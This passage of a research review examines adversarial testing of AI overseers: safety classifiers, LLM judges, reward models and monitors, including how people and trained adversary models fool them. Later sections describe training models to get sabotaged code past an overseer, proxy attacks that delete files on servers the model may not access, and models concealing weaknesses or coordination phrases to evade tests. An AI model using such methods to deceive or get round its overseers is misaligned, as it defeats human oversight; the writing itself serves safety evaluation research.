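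They accept that ordinary tests also have a problem, because once models are nearly always right, a test must be enormous to distinguish between them. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%. But they prefer larger, harder and better-labelled samples of the whole task to samples of one model's failures.

Bowman and Dahl do see a use for adversaries in contests that compare how hard it is to collect valid failures for each of several systems. The adversaries search for each system's failures separately, so no system is tested on examples collected to fool another.

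Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran an experiment that bears on both the coverage of adversarially collected test sets and their value for training. They randomly assigned 741 people to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages for the same base pay of $0.75 per five questions. The first two groups also earned $0.15 for each question that fooled their model. Random assignment means that differences between the groups' questions come from the presence of the model and the bonus rather than from who chose to take part.

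The questions that fooled BERT included fewer that began with "when" or "who". In two samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and names, and that writers noticed and asked about them less often. Bowman and Dahl warned of such gaps, and this one makes the set a weak test of how well a model answers questions about dates.

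To measure how useful adversarial questions are for training, Kaushik and colleagues made three training sets with the same number of questions from each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions people wrote while trying to fool BERT, including failed attempts. The third contained ordinary questions.

Training on the questions written to fool a model helped on other adversarial tests. On three test sets that another team had built with different models in the loop, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher when trained on these questions than when trained on ordinary ones. But on 9 of 12 datasets from outside the experiment, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions, and on 6 of those 9 the gap was more than 10 points. One exception was DROP, which its creators had also collected adversarially.

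Much of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions, 30.3% after training on the random selection of adversarial questions, and 23.5% after training only on fooling questions. Across models and datasets, training on the random selection usually worked better than training on the fooling questions, even on adversarial tests. Discarding an adversary's failed attempts therefore seems to be a mistake when the questions will be used for training.

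Adding the models' original training data narrowed the gap, though training on ordinary questions still gave better results on several datasets. Changing the writers' task might also help. Kaushik and colleagues propose giving people an existing question to edit, so that they start from something realistic. Kiela and colleagues had tried this for sentiment analysis and found that people who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied examples than people who wrote from scratch.

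### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues' writers faced a model that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested what happens when the loop runs for much longer and the model keeps improving. To make this affordable, they limited NLI to statements about ten paragraphs from old scientific, historical, biographical and narrative books. They also used only two labels, for whether or not the statement follows from the paragraph.

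Wallace and colleagues compared three groups of writers. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a model that stayed fixed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, 550 in each of 20 rounds. At least three other people labelled each statement, and about 7,000 to 7,700 statements per group passed this check.

Eight researchers wrote the final test of about 1,000 statements without a model in the loop, aiming to cover many kinds of reasoning. The experiment needed a test written this way because a test made of fooling examples would have favored training on fooling examples, as happened in the question-answering experiment.

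Over the first four rounds, the ordinary statements were the best training data. Their benefit then levelled off, while models trained on statements from the changing loop kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements from the changing loop was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on statements written against the fixed model scored between the two. People averaged 93.2%.

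People fooled the fixed model at about the same rate from beginning to end, so they had no reason to look for new tricks, which helps explain the difference. They fooled the changing model less often over time, and their statements became grammatically more complex. These statements were also more varied, and their labels were harder to guess without the paragraph. A model that saw only the statement guessed the label correctly 75% of the time for ordinary statements and 70% of the time for those written against the changing model.

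Each statement from the loop cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because people took longer to write and check it. Kiela and colleagues report a similar ratio, with an item in Adversarial NLI costing about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two older NLI datasets. Wallace and colleagues argue that the loop was still worth the extra money, because the benefit of adding more ordinary statements had levelled off.

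Their result is narrow, because the models were trained and tested on the same ten paragraphs, with around 700 training statements per paragraph. On two outside NLI tests, none of the three kinds of training data changed the models' performance much. The benefit also shrank when Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same statements. Its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary statements and 85.8% with those from the changing loop, a 16% reduction in errors. Some of what the writers found was evidently specific to the model they were trying to fool.

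So the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Neither showed a general benefit on new material, but the longer one showed a clear benefit on material the loop had covered thoroughly. The method therefore suits an overseer with a limited job, such as a monitor for one coding agent, better than a judge that has to handle anything.

The experiment also only partly answers Bowman and Dahl. It shows that a long search can produce broad training data, which they had doubted, but it doesn't show that the mined statements would make a good test. To measure the benefit of training on those statements, Wallace and colleagues needed a test built without mining.

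### Classifiers that let text through or block it

A safety classifier is closer to an overseer, because its output determines whether someone sees a piece of text. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues ran an early adversarial loop on a classifier for offensive messages. People wrote the messages, but a developer could use the same kind of classifier to screen a chatbot's replies.

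Workers tried to get messages past the classifier that would be unacceptable in a friendly online conversation with a stranger. They could earn up to five points in a session, with two attempts for each point. Against the first classifier, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, they averaged 4.56 points. After one retraining they averaged 2.56, and after another 1.6. In the later rounds a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one, but this hardly affected the scores, because less than 1% of all messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original.

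People wrote subtler offensive messages when they were trying to fool a classifier. Profanity appeared in 13 of 100 sampled messages written without a classifier, and in none of 100 from the first adversarial round. Figurative language, negation and references to outside knowledge became more common.

Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, while the classifier still received only the reply. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89. One worker told someone who loved to read that reading the menu didn't count, which is insulting only in context. Three rounds of repairs had made the classifier harder to fool with single messages, but it still lacked the conversation that made replies like this one offensive. When Dinan and colleagues trained new classifiers on such replies, those that also received the conversation did better.

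The mined messages revealed a weakness that ordinary test messages did not. Dinan and colleagues trained a comparison classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that people had written without trying to fool a model. It scored 88.0 on similar messages but only 41.8 on the mined ones, by a measure that combines how many offensive messages a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. The mined messages had not been required to fool this classifier, so its low score was not guaranteed. But it shared most of its training data with the original classifier, which every mined message had fooled, and that probably lowered the score.

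Training on the mined messages roughly doubled the share of the classifier's flags that were false alarms on ordinary Wikipedia comments. The original classifier caught 81.5% of the offensive comments, and 85.3% of its flags were right. After three adversarial rounds, it caught 86.1%, but only 71.4% of its flags were right. The comparison classifier, trained on just as many new messages, changed much less. It caught 82.0%, and 82.2% of its flags were right.

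A likely reason is that workers searched for only one kind of error. Every mined message was offensive, and the harmless messages in the new training data came from ordinary small talk, not selected for difficulty. The classifier was therefore trained on many subtle insults but no harmless messages that resembled them. Dinan and colleagues also tuned its threshold on adversarial data, which may have made it flag even more messages. A test with the same imbalance would make the problem worse, since an overseer could raise its score by flagging more of everything.

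The hate speech project on Dynabench dealt with this by collecting pairs. Trained analysts took about half of the entries in the last three of four rounds and made the smallest change that would turn a hateful statement into a harmless one, or the reverse. A classifier that labels everything hateful gets one of each pair wrong. Across 41,255 entries, the analysts' confirmed success rate at fooling the model was 43.9%. The final classifier scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models reported in the HateCheck paper. This is better evidence that the training helped than a high score on the project's own entries, though HateCheck also consists of chosen cases rather than a sample of real posts.

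### Time to failure

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that most resembles the testing of a modern monitor. The researchers, mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a language model add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt. A classifier blocked any sentence that it scored as too likely to describe an injury to a character. Letting an injury through stood in for a catastrophe that an overseer must never allow.

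Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts and then attacked it in three ways, retraining after each. First, contractors wrote excerpts by hand that fooled the classifier. GPT-3 then paraphrased those excerpts, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled it. Finally, contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept the total amount of training data the same each time, replacing ordinary examples with ones that had fooled the classifier.

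Ziegler and colleagues measured progress by how long people needed to find a failure. In the main comparison, they divided the total time spent attacking a classifier by the number of successes, so the result includes time spent on unsuccessful attempts. Each working day, they assigned each contractor a classifier at random without revealing which one. Other contractors confirmed that the sentences described injuries.

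| | First classifier | After all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (95% interval: 16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time people needed to fool the classifier, with or without the tool. The improvement without the tool shows that the classifier had not merely learned to resist the tool's suggestions. Most of the failures that contractors found in the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so retraining had not introduced them. Forgetting, which can stall the loop in theory, was not a serious problem over these three rounds.

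The retrained classifier takes twice as long to fool, which would deter a casual attacker somewhat but hardly hinder a persistent one. If failures turn up at random at a constant average rate, someone who spends an hour with the tool would have a 99% chance of fooling the first classifier and a 90% chance of fooling the final one. Without the tool, the chance of fooling the final classifier in an hour would be about 74%.

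The ordinary test could not detect even this much progress. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and final classifiers each missed 2 of those 2,447, and one version in between missed 3. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. If retraining had halved the rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

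A longer time to failure establishes that the classifier became harder for these people to fool with these methods, a difference that 100,000 labelled excerpts could not show. It therefore doesn't establish that the classifier became safer in ordinary use, where the miss rate may have halved or stayed the same.

Both results depend on an unusually strict threshold. The classifiers blocked any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, so they rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. That was acceptable here because the language model could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A monitor that interrupted a coding agent on a quarter of its harmless actions would be useless. Unlike in Dinan and colleagues' experiment, retraining did not noticeably raise the false alarm rate, which was 25.5% for the first classifier and 24.5% for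 the last.

Time to failure also depends on what counts as a failure. One of the researchers rated the severity of ten failures for each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found those of the retrained classifiers somewhat milder. The worst failure for the first classifier clearly implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final one only hinted that someone's father had died. The doubling in time to failure may therefore understate how much harder it became to find a failure of a given severity.

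But the researchers, using the same tool and their own ideas about where to look, got plainer descriptions of injury past the retrained classifiers than the contractors did. The contractors had tended to write borderline cases, which met the definition and earned credit. A developer who reports the average time for hired contractors may therefore badly overestimate how long a skilled adversary would need to produce a serious failure.

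Larger groups aren't necessarily better at fooling a model either. Romero Diaz and colleagues needed about 26 minutes per successful question when one of them worked alone, 46 minutes of combined working time in pairs, and 74 in threes. The groups spent time debating which questions would work. These averages rest on only 21, 19 and 5 successes, and the people in each group varied. Ziegler and colleagues' figure is also 26 minutes, but the two figures don't show which model is more robust, because the tasks, writers and scoring differ.

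Within a single experiment, time to failure has advantages over the fooling rate. A writer can inflate the fooling rate by submitting only polished attempts, or deflate it by submitting many careless ones, but time to failure counts the hours spent in either case. Measuring time to failure also comes close to the contest that Bowman and Dahl favour, because people search for failures in each system separately. A fair comparison needs the same pool of people, the same tools and pay, and the same standard for a confirmed failure. It should also report severity alongside time, so that a borderline failure found quickly doesn't count for as much as a severe one that took longer to find.

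The measure still works when a search finds no failures. If failures turn up at a constant average rate, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule applies to hours as well as cases. Three hundred hours of searching without a failure would give a 95% lower bound of about 100 hours on the average time to find one. As with failed attempts, the bound applies only to adversaries with similar skills and methods.

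Ziegler and colleagues' classifier had only 304 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They expected a larger classifier to make far fewer mistakes, but thought the situation would be essentially the same, because even the best models of the time failed to understand much that people understand. The absolute time contractors took to find each failure certainly won't carry over to the far more capable models that now serve as judges and monitors. If a contractor needs weeks to find each failure, a study on this scale would produce too few failures to compare two versions of an overseer.

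The method itself would carry over to a test like Apollo Research's of Anthropic's coding monitor. Recording the hours spent on each confirmed successful attack, before and after the monitor is repaired, would show whether new attacks had become harder to find, which a miss rate alone does not show.

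## Test items generated or filtered by models

Paying people to fool an overseer becomes impractical once each failure takes days to find. Models can produce candidate test items much faster. Researchers have a model write wrong answers that look right, run a program that searches for answers an overseer scores wrongly, or keep only the items in an existing pool that models get wrong. Many projects combine these methods, but each method introduces its own distortions.

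### Writing a deceptive wrong answer

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early test set for judges. Each of its 419 items has an instruction, an answer that follows it and an answer that doesn't, and the judge has to pick the one that does. In the largest adversarial group, with 134 items, the wrong answer is a good answer to a slightly different instruction.

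To make these pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction from a public dataset and searched the same dataset for another that was close in meaning, but not too close. They used a weak model's answer to the original instruction as the correct answer, and the dataset's answer to the other instruction, written by a person or a stronger model, as the wrong one.

Suppose the original instruction asks for three houseplants safe for cats, and the other asks for three for beginners. The weak model answers the original with a bare list of spider plant, Boston fern and parlour palm. The stronger model answers the other, recommending the snake plant, the pothos and the ZZ plant in three tidy paragraphs with advice on light and watering. The second answer is better written, but all three of its plants are toxic to cats. The two instructions must not be too close, because if the other had asked for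 plants that won't harm a kitten, the polished answer would also have been correct and the label would have been wrong.

For other items, the researchers had GPT-4 write the second instruction or asked it directly for a plausible wrong answer. Asking directly usually failed because most of the answers were correct or obviously wrong. The researchers also wrote 46 items by hand.

Zeng and colleagues then had four judges built on ChatGPT compare the two answers in each candidate pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. They discarded any pair on which most verdicts were right, checked the rest by hand, and repaired or dropped those without a clearly better answer. Two researchers who hadn't seen the labels judged 60 of the adversarial pairs and agreed on 57.

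In 2023, GPT-4 with a simple prompt was right on 93.5% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs and 73.1% of its adversarial ones. The best prompt raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 82.8%. Judges built on ChatGPT did no better than guessing, as was likely, since ChatGPT had filtered the pairs. But judges built on Llama 2 did about as badly, so ChatGPT wasn't the only model that favoured polished answers. Two reward models picked the right answer in 31% and 38% of the adversarial pairs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6% when it reasoned before giving a verdict, because the reasoning often favoured the more polished answer.

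LLMBar is still hard for small judges. *VERA* (2026) introduces a training method with which an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 65.0% on the adversarial pairs and a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.2%. The best competing methods scored 59.6% and 57.1%. Even the larger judge scored lower than GPT-4 had with a simple prompt three years earlier.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 judges, including much stronger ones, on longer material. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same reference document and planted one flaw in one turn of the worse conversation. For example, a user might ask about the dose for children when the document covers only adults, and the assistant might invent a figure. In the better conversation, the assistant faces the same situation but says that the document doesn't give the answer. A judge therefore can't find the flaw just by looking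 for a question the document doesn't answer.

A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types of flaw that turn contains. If each conversation has five turns, a random guess is right 1 time in 70. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and GPT-5.5 second. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's leading model at the time, came eleventh, below Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of four rewritten prompts raised its accuracy to Sonnet's.

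GPT-5.5 ranked as high as it did partly because it had written the test. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first. A model's score on items it wrote is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with other judges, but such items are still useful for ranking the others.

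### Searching against an overseer's score

A search for answers that fool an overseer can use the overseer's own scores, feedback that a model writing deceptive answers doesn't have. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) applies this kind of search to reward models. It starts with one model trained on the answers people preferred, which writes good answers, and another trained on the same preferences reversed, which writes bad ones.

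As the model that writes good answers generates text, a program takes the few words the model is most likely to write next, uses the reward model to score the answer so far with each word added, and favours the word with the lowest score. The finished answer should still be good, because every word was one the model was likely to write, but the reward model should rate it badly. With the model that writes bad answers, the program favours the highest-scoring words. The search succeeds if a good answer scores below the rejected answer from the original pair, or a bad one scores above the preferred answer.

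Pathmanathan and Huang compared this search with random edits and with prompting a large model to alter particular qualities of an answer. The search was clearly better at finding good answers with low scores. It was only about as effective as the other methods at finding bad answers with high scores, the false acceptances that do the most damage in training.

The labels may also be wrong. A program that keeps choosing low-scoring words may cause even a good model to write a bad answer, in which case the low score is correct. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to estimate how often the altered answers kept their quality, but collected no new human labels before using the answers for training.

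To repair a reward model, they took the 5% of training pairs that it ranked most confidently, generated altered versions of both answers, and retrained it with these added, which enlarged the training data by a tenth. They then tested the retrained models on four changes that the search had not produced: another model padded the answers, capitalised harmful words, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse with capitalised words.

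The repair carried over to items from outside the search, but this was tested with only four simple surface changes. The retrained reward model also did slightly worse on unaltered answers, making three and nine more errors than the original on two sets of 512 pairs.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for requests on which a language model and its reward model both fail. If the language model gives a harmful answer and the reward model rates it highly, further training will reinforce the behaviour.

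In ARES, an attacking model combines a topic, a claimed identity, a goal and a tactic into a request, then writes one harmful reply and one safe reply. The reward model scores both replies. The language model being tested also answers the request, and an AI judge rates how harmful its answer is. The program gives more weight to components that have worked, so the search concentrates on weak areas. It caps each component's weight to keep the search from relying on a single one.

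Liang and colleagues repair the reward model before using it to retrain the language model, since a faulty reward model would reinforce the same mistakes. Before the repair, 63.5% of the search's attempts exposed a failure in one or both models, compared with 4.3% for the same kind of search afterwards. The drop is large, but it measures resistance to a search the system had just been trained against.

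The tests on outside material are more convincing. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95%. Training on a larger general safety dataset raised it only to 88%. On StrongREJECT, another public set, the share rose from 79% to 97%, compared with 94% for the general data. The repaired model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%. Without training examples of harmless requests that look harmful, it would have refused 19%.

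These results measure the language model, so most of the evidence that its overseer, the reward model, improved is indirect. When Liang and colleagues retrained the language model on 3,000 successful requests but kept the original reward model, it gave safe answers to 86% of HarmBench prompts. Repairing both models with only 2,000 samples raised this to 91%, so the better reward model probably helped. They also report that the repaired reward model did better on the adversarial items in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, without losing general ability.

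### Filtering a pool for items that models miss

Filtering needs no new writing. AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, removes the items in a dataset that a chosen adversary model finds easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter test sets:

1. They partly train the adversary on the task, then use it to convert every item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
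2. They fit many simple classifiers to these numbers, each on a different random selection of training items.
3. They remove every test item that enough of the classifiers get right. With 100 classifiers and a threshold of 75%, an item that 80 of them get right goes and an item that 60 get right stays.
4. They drop the easiest training items too, and repeat the process until a round removes few of them.

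An item is easy for the adversary if a simple classifier can predict the right answer from the adversary's representation of it. The classifiers are never trained on the test items, so the filter can't memorise them.

Phang and colleagues ran the filter with 18 adversaries on four datasets, two for natural language inference and two for commonsense questions. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on each filtered set. Stronger adversaries generally left harder sets. On one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would give about 33%.

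The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, partly by chance. If 18 models score between 35% and 45%, neighbours in the ranking are on average only 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2.2 points, so many of them would change places on a new sample of items. On the commonsense questions, where scores remained more spread out, the stronger models usually stayed ahead, but their exact order still depended on the adversary.

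When the adversary and the model under test came from the same pretrained model, almost every tested model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Chance doesn't explain these drops. The filter had kept items that were hard for that particular model family. A developer who filters a pool of items with one judge and then tests another judge built from the same pretrained model will therefore underestimate the second judge.

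The filter also tended to keep items on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each item in the inference datasets, and they agreed less on the items that survived. Agreement tended to be lower when the adversary was stronger. Some of these items may be difficult but correctly labelled, while others are ambiguous or mislabelled.

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of adversaries, which might spread the penalty across model families. This wouldn't resolve disagreement among annotators, which appeared with every adversary. To address the disagreement, they suggest collecting more labels and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide. If three people in five choose one label and two choose another, a good prediction would be 60% and 40%, whereas ordinary accuracy scoring counts the minority's answer as wrong.

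### Making hard items without relying on one model's errors

The 139 pairs that Li and colleagues built without looking at any judge's errors are one of two hard subsets of JudgeReva, their set of planted errors. The other holds the 245 pairs that at least one of their seven judges got wrong. The two subsets have very different mixtures of errors:

| Planted error | Whole pool | Chosen by judges' errors | Built without them |
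|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | 25% | 62% | 28% |
| Reversed logic | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| Overstated claim | 25% | 16% | 25% |
| Omitted condition | 25% | 16% | 22% |

One weak judge largely explains the difference. GPT-4o-mini was right on only 12.5% of the fabricated facts in the error-based subset, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 92.4%. Most of those items are therefore there because GPT-4o-mini missed them, although the set was meant to challenge judges in general.

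Li and colleagues built the other subset by having Gemini 2.5 Pro make both answers in a pair less clear-cut. It added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one, but kept the planted error. This worked in 139 of 288 attempts. The judges' overall accuracy on the new pairs ranged from 51.1% to 76.3%, whereas most judges had exceeded 90% on most measures in the full set.

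This avoids choosing items by the errors of the judges under test, but it has other weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the seven judges, and may be less easily fooled by its own edits. The label also depends on the added flaw being minor, because if Gemini damages the correct answer too much, a judge that prefers the other answer may be right.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) take a different precaution in *Aligning Autoresearch* with AutoBenchmark, a system from Meta in which an AI agent builds a benchmark and revises it over ten rounds. After each round, two models attempt the tasks, and the agent sees their results. An outside model, Nvidia's Nemotron, also attempts the tasks, but the agent never sees its results. If the tasks became harder for the first two models but not for Nemotron, the agent would have found those two models' particular weaknesses instead of making the tasks harder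 in general.

One of the benchmarks resembles a test for judges: models must decide whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the reviewer's objection. When the agent had only a one-sentence brief from a human, it made a version on which the two models in the loop scored about 84 out of 100 and Nemotron scored 81. When it had detailed human instructions and selected source material, the models in the loop scored 43.5 and 51.2 and Nemotron scored 39.1, so the added difficulty carried over to a model outside the loop.

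Claude Opus 5 attempted only the final versions, and its score dropped less, from 83.1 to 65.9. Some of the difficulty may therefore affect only weaker models. Each version has ten tasks, so small differences between these scores mean little.

A low score can also come from a broken task. Before any model attempts the tasks, AutoBenchmark runs the agent's own reference solution through the grader and requires a score of at least 0.9. This rules out many impossible tasks. Five AI reviews then check the benchmark for other faults. In one case, they found that files meant to contain neutral evidence gave away the answers. In another, they found that the agent had cited a book chapter but saved only a website's home page. In a third, they judged the hardest version yet to be infeasible and rejected it, so the agent couldn't build on it.

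Muse Spark 1.1 creates the tasks, attempts them, grades the answers and carries out all five reviews. Nemotron and Opus 5 provide an independent check on difficulty, but not on whether the labels and grading rules are right. If Muse Spark is wrong about a topic, it could write a faulty task, a matching reference solution and a favourable review.

### When AI judges certify the labels

An AI judge can check thousands of generated items cheaply, but it can mislabel most of them when the items come from a search. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers attacked four language models and used an AI judge built for StrongREJECT to pick out the harmful answers. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that the judge had flagged and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, so the judge was wrong about the other 78%. (The paper prints these two percentages the wrong way round.)

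The human labellers counted an answer as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would have failed, so an overly strict definition of harm doesn't explain this result. The researchers had people label only the answers the judge flagged, so the 78% isn't the judge's error rate across all answers, and the sample can't show how many harmful answers it missed.

The main problem is that a search multiplies a judge's mistakes. One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 answers to a request and keeps those the judge flags as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false successes from 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison, this attack had the highest apparent success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false flags. Human labellers also didn't consistently rate the answers as more harmful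 when the attacks ran for longer.

The same thing can happen when a second judge supplies the labels for a mined test set, and a vote among several judges doesn't reliably prevent it. For some kinds of request, the four judges in the study agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time. On the answers that every other judge got wrong, they were right only 17% to 30% of the time.

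The researchers also tried keeping only the 41 kinds of request that judges handled best, which raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Filtering this way may make attacks easier to compare, but a test set for overseers needs the requests it removes, which judges find harder.

Tang and colleagues make their AI checker's job easier by telling it which conversation should be worse, which turn should contain the flaw and what type of flaw it should be. The checker then has to confirm only that the flaw is there and that the reference document supports everything else. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 821 passed. The researchers then dropped another 118 on which every judge gave the same result, since those can't help to rank judges.

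Tang and colleagues then inspected a random 120 of the remaining 703 pairs and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label. Most of these were among the pairs that judges found hardest, so the team removed the 17 and also dropped the hardest 5% of the rest, another 34 pairs. That probably isn't enough. If 17 in 120 is typical, about 100 of the 703 pairs had a faulty label, and roughly 50 would remain among the final 652 even if all 34 dropped pairs were faulty. This estimate could be well off because the sample is small.

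These labels matter less for ranking judges than for training them. Putting the hardest 5% of pairs back barely changed the ranking of the 21 judges. But when Tang and colleagues trained a small judge on the hardest fifth of the pairs, it did less than half as well as one trained on the same number of easier pairs. Wrong labels are probably only part of the reason, since hard pairs may be difficult to learn from even when their labels are right.

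## Models trained to win an overseer's approval

Most of the searches described so far look for one test item at a time. Researchers can also train a model to be the adversary by rewarding it whenever the overseer approves one of its bad outputs. After enough training, the model can write such outputs for problems it has never seen, so it can supply as many mined items as a tester wants. This also tests the overseer under realistic conditions, because any model trained on an overseer's scores is rewarded when the overseer mistakenly scores a bad output highly.

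### Local adequacy and proxy failures

In 2023, AI safety researchers proposed meta-level adversarial evaluation, which uses trained adversaries to decide whether oversight is good enough for a particular job. Oversight here means the whole process that turns an action into a verdict or reward, including any people and AI assistants who take part. Evaluators search for models whose misbehaviour gets past this process, whereas in an ordinary, object-level evaluation they search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

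The proposal calls oversight locally adequate if it can recognise the harmful actions that one model would take in one setting, at least where the model itself knows they are harmful. This is a modest standard, since it doesn't require the overseer to withstand every conceivable adversary. However, developers have to repeat the test for each new model and each use, because oversight that is adequate for a writing assistant may not be adequate for the same model working as a programmer.

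Developers can't see the failures their oversight misses, so they need a proxy failure that is as hard to get past the overseer as the real one but can be detected in another way. For example, they may worry that a model will write code that secretly breaks the security of a data centre. They could train a copy of the model to write code that looks harmless but, when run, deletes a particular file on a server the model has no permission to use. The overseer reads the code, and the testers check whether the file is gone. To delete the file, the model has to gain access to the server, which is also the hardest part of the real attack.

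Developers can get trusted labels by altering a task so that the bad action leaves a visible trace. They can also pay for much more careful checking in the test than they could afford in training, or move to a subject where someone knows more than the overseer does. For example, if mathematicians are going to oversee a model's work in a new field, the testers can find people who know as little about number theory as the mathematicians know about that field, have them oversee answers in number theory, and let number theorists supply the labels. Old political forecasts work similarly, because the testers know what happened next and can hide it from the overseer.

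One method in the proposal needs no labels. The testers train two copies of a model to give contradictory answers that both win the overseer's approval. If they succeed, the overseer has approved at least one wrong answer. If they fail, the overseer may still be pushing both copies towards the same wrong answer.

With labels available, the testers can train the adversary on a weighted difference between two scores:

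reward = α × (overseer's score) − (1 − α) × (trusted score)

Suppose a sound program scores 0.9 from both the overseer and the trusted check, while a sabotaged one scores 0.85 from the overseer and 0.1 on the trusted check. When α = 1, only the overseer's score matters, so training favours the sound program. When α = 0.5, the sound program earns a reward of 0 and the sabotaged one earns 0.375. The sabotaged program earns more for any α below about 0.94. If the overseer had scored the sabotaged program at 0.2 instead, that program would earn more only for α below about 0.53, and its low score would reveal the sabotage.

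The testers train the adversary at several values of α to learn how much true quality it can destroy for each point it loses with the overseer. They then look for the worst model whose scores from the overseer still seem normal. The proposal's suggested criterion is an average score above the tenth percentile of scores in ordinary training, with no single action scoring far below any seen there.

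The more common test, called sandwiching, trains a model on the overseer's scores and then has experts check the model's work. A model can do well on this test because it happens to produce good work, even if the overseer would have approved much worse work. It might also behave well only on subjects where it predicts that experts will check. Training a model to misbehave rules out both explanations for a good result.

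### When a failed attempt is good evidence

If testers try to train such an adversary and fail, they have evidence that the oversight is locally adequate, but only if the proxy is about as easy to hide as the real failure and the training brings out everything the model can do.

The second condition may not hold, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. For this reason, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of a judge's weaknesses training will exploit, based on how often the model already produces wrong answers of the kind the judge accepts. A model that wanted to save a weakness for later use could avoid exploiting it during the test. The proposal gives the example of a secret phrase that copies of a model would use to coordinate a rebellion. Training can't reward the model for revealing a phrase it never says.

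The researchers suggested adding expert demonstrations for the model to imitate and testing whether it understands its own internals well enough to interfere with its training. They thought these measures would be enough in most important settings but gave little evidence. Testers could also plant a known blind spot to see whether the adversary is strong enough, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with image classifiers.

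The first condition is harder to check. An overseer might notice a command that deletes a file but miss a subtle security hole, and the test would then make the overseer look better than it is. Testers also have to think of the kinds of deception worth testing. The proposal argues that thinking of a deception is much easier than carrying it out, so people could anticipate the strategies of models somewhat smarter than themselves, but it predicts that this approach will eventually stop working.

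Even a successful attempt proves only that a bad model can win approval, not that ordinary training would produce one. The researchers were not very worried about flaws in a reward model that stands in for slower, more careful oversight, since developers can keep retraining it as the main model learns. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which they cite as an opposing view, warns that a model is more likely to exploit an overseer that supplies its training signal. The two views differ mainly on whether retraining can keep up with the main model.

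### Simulated overseers in a word game

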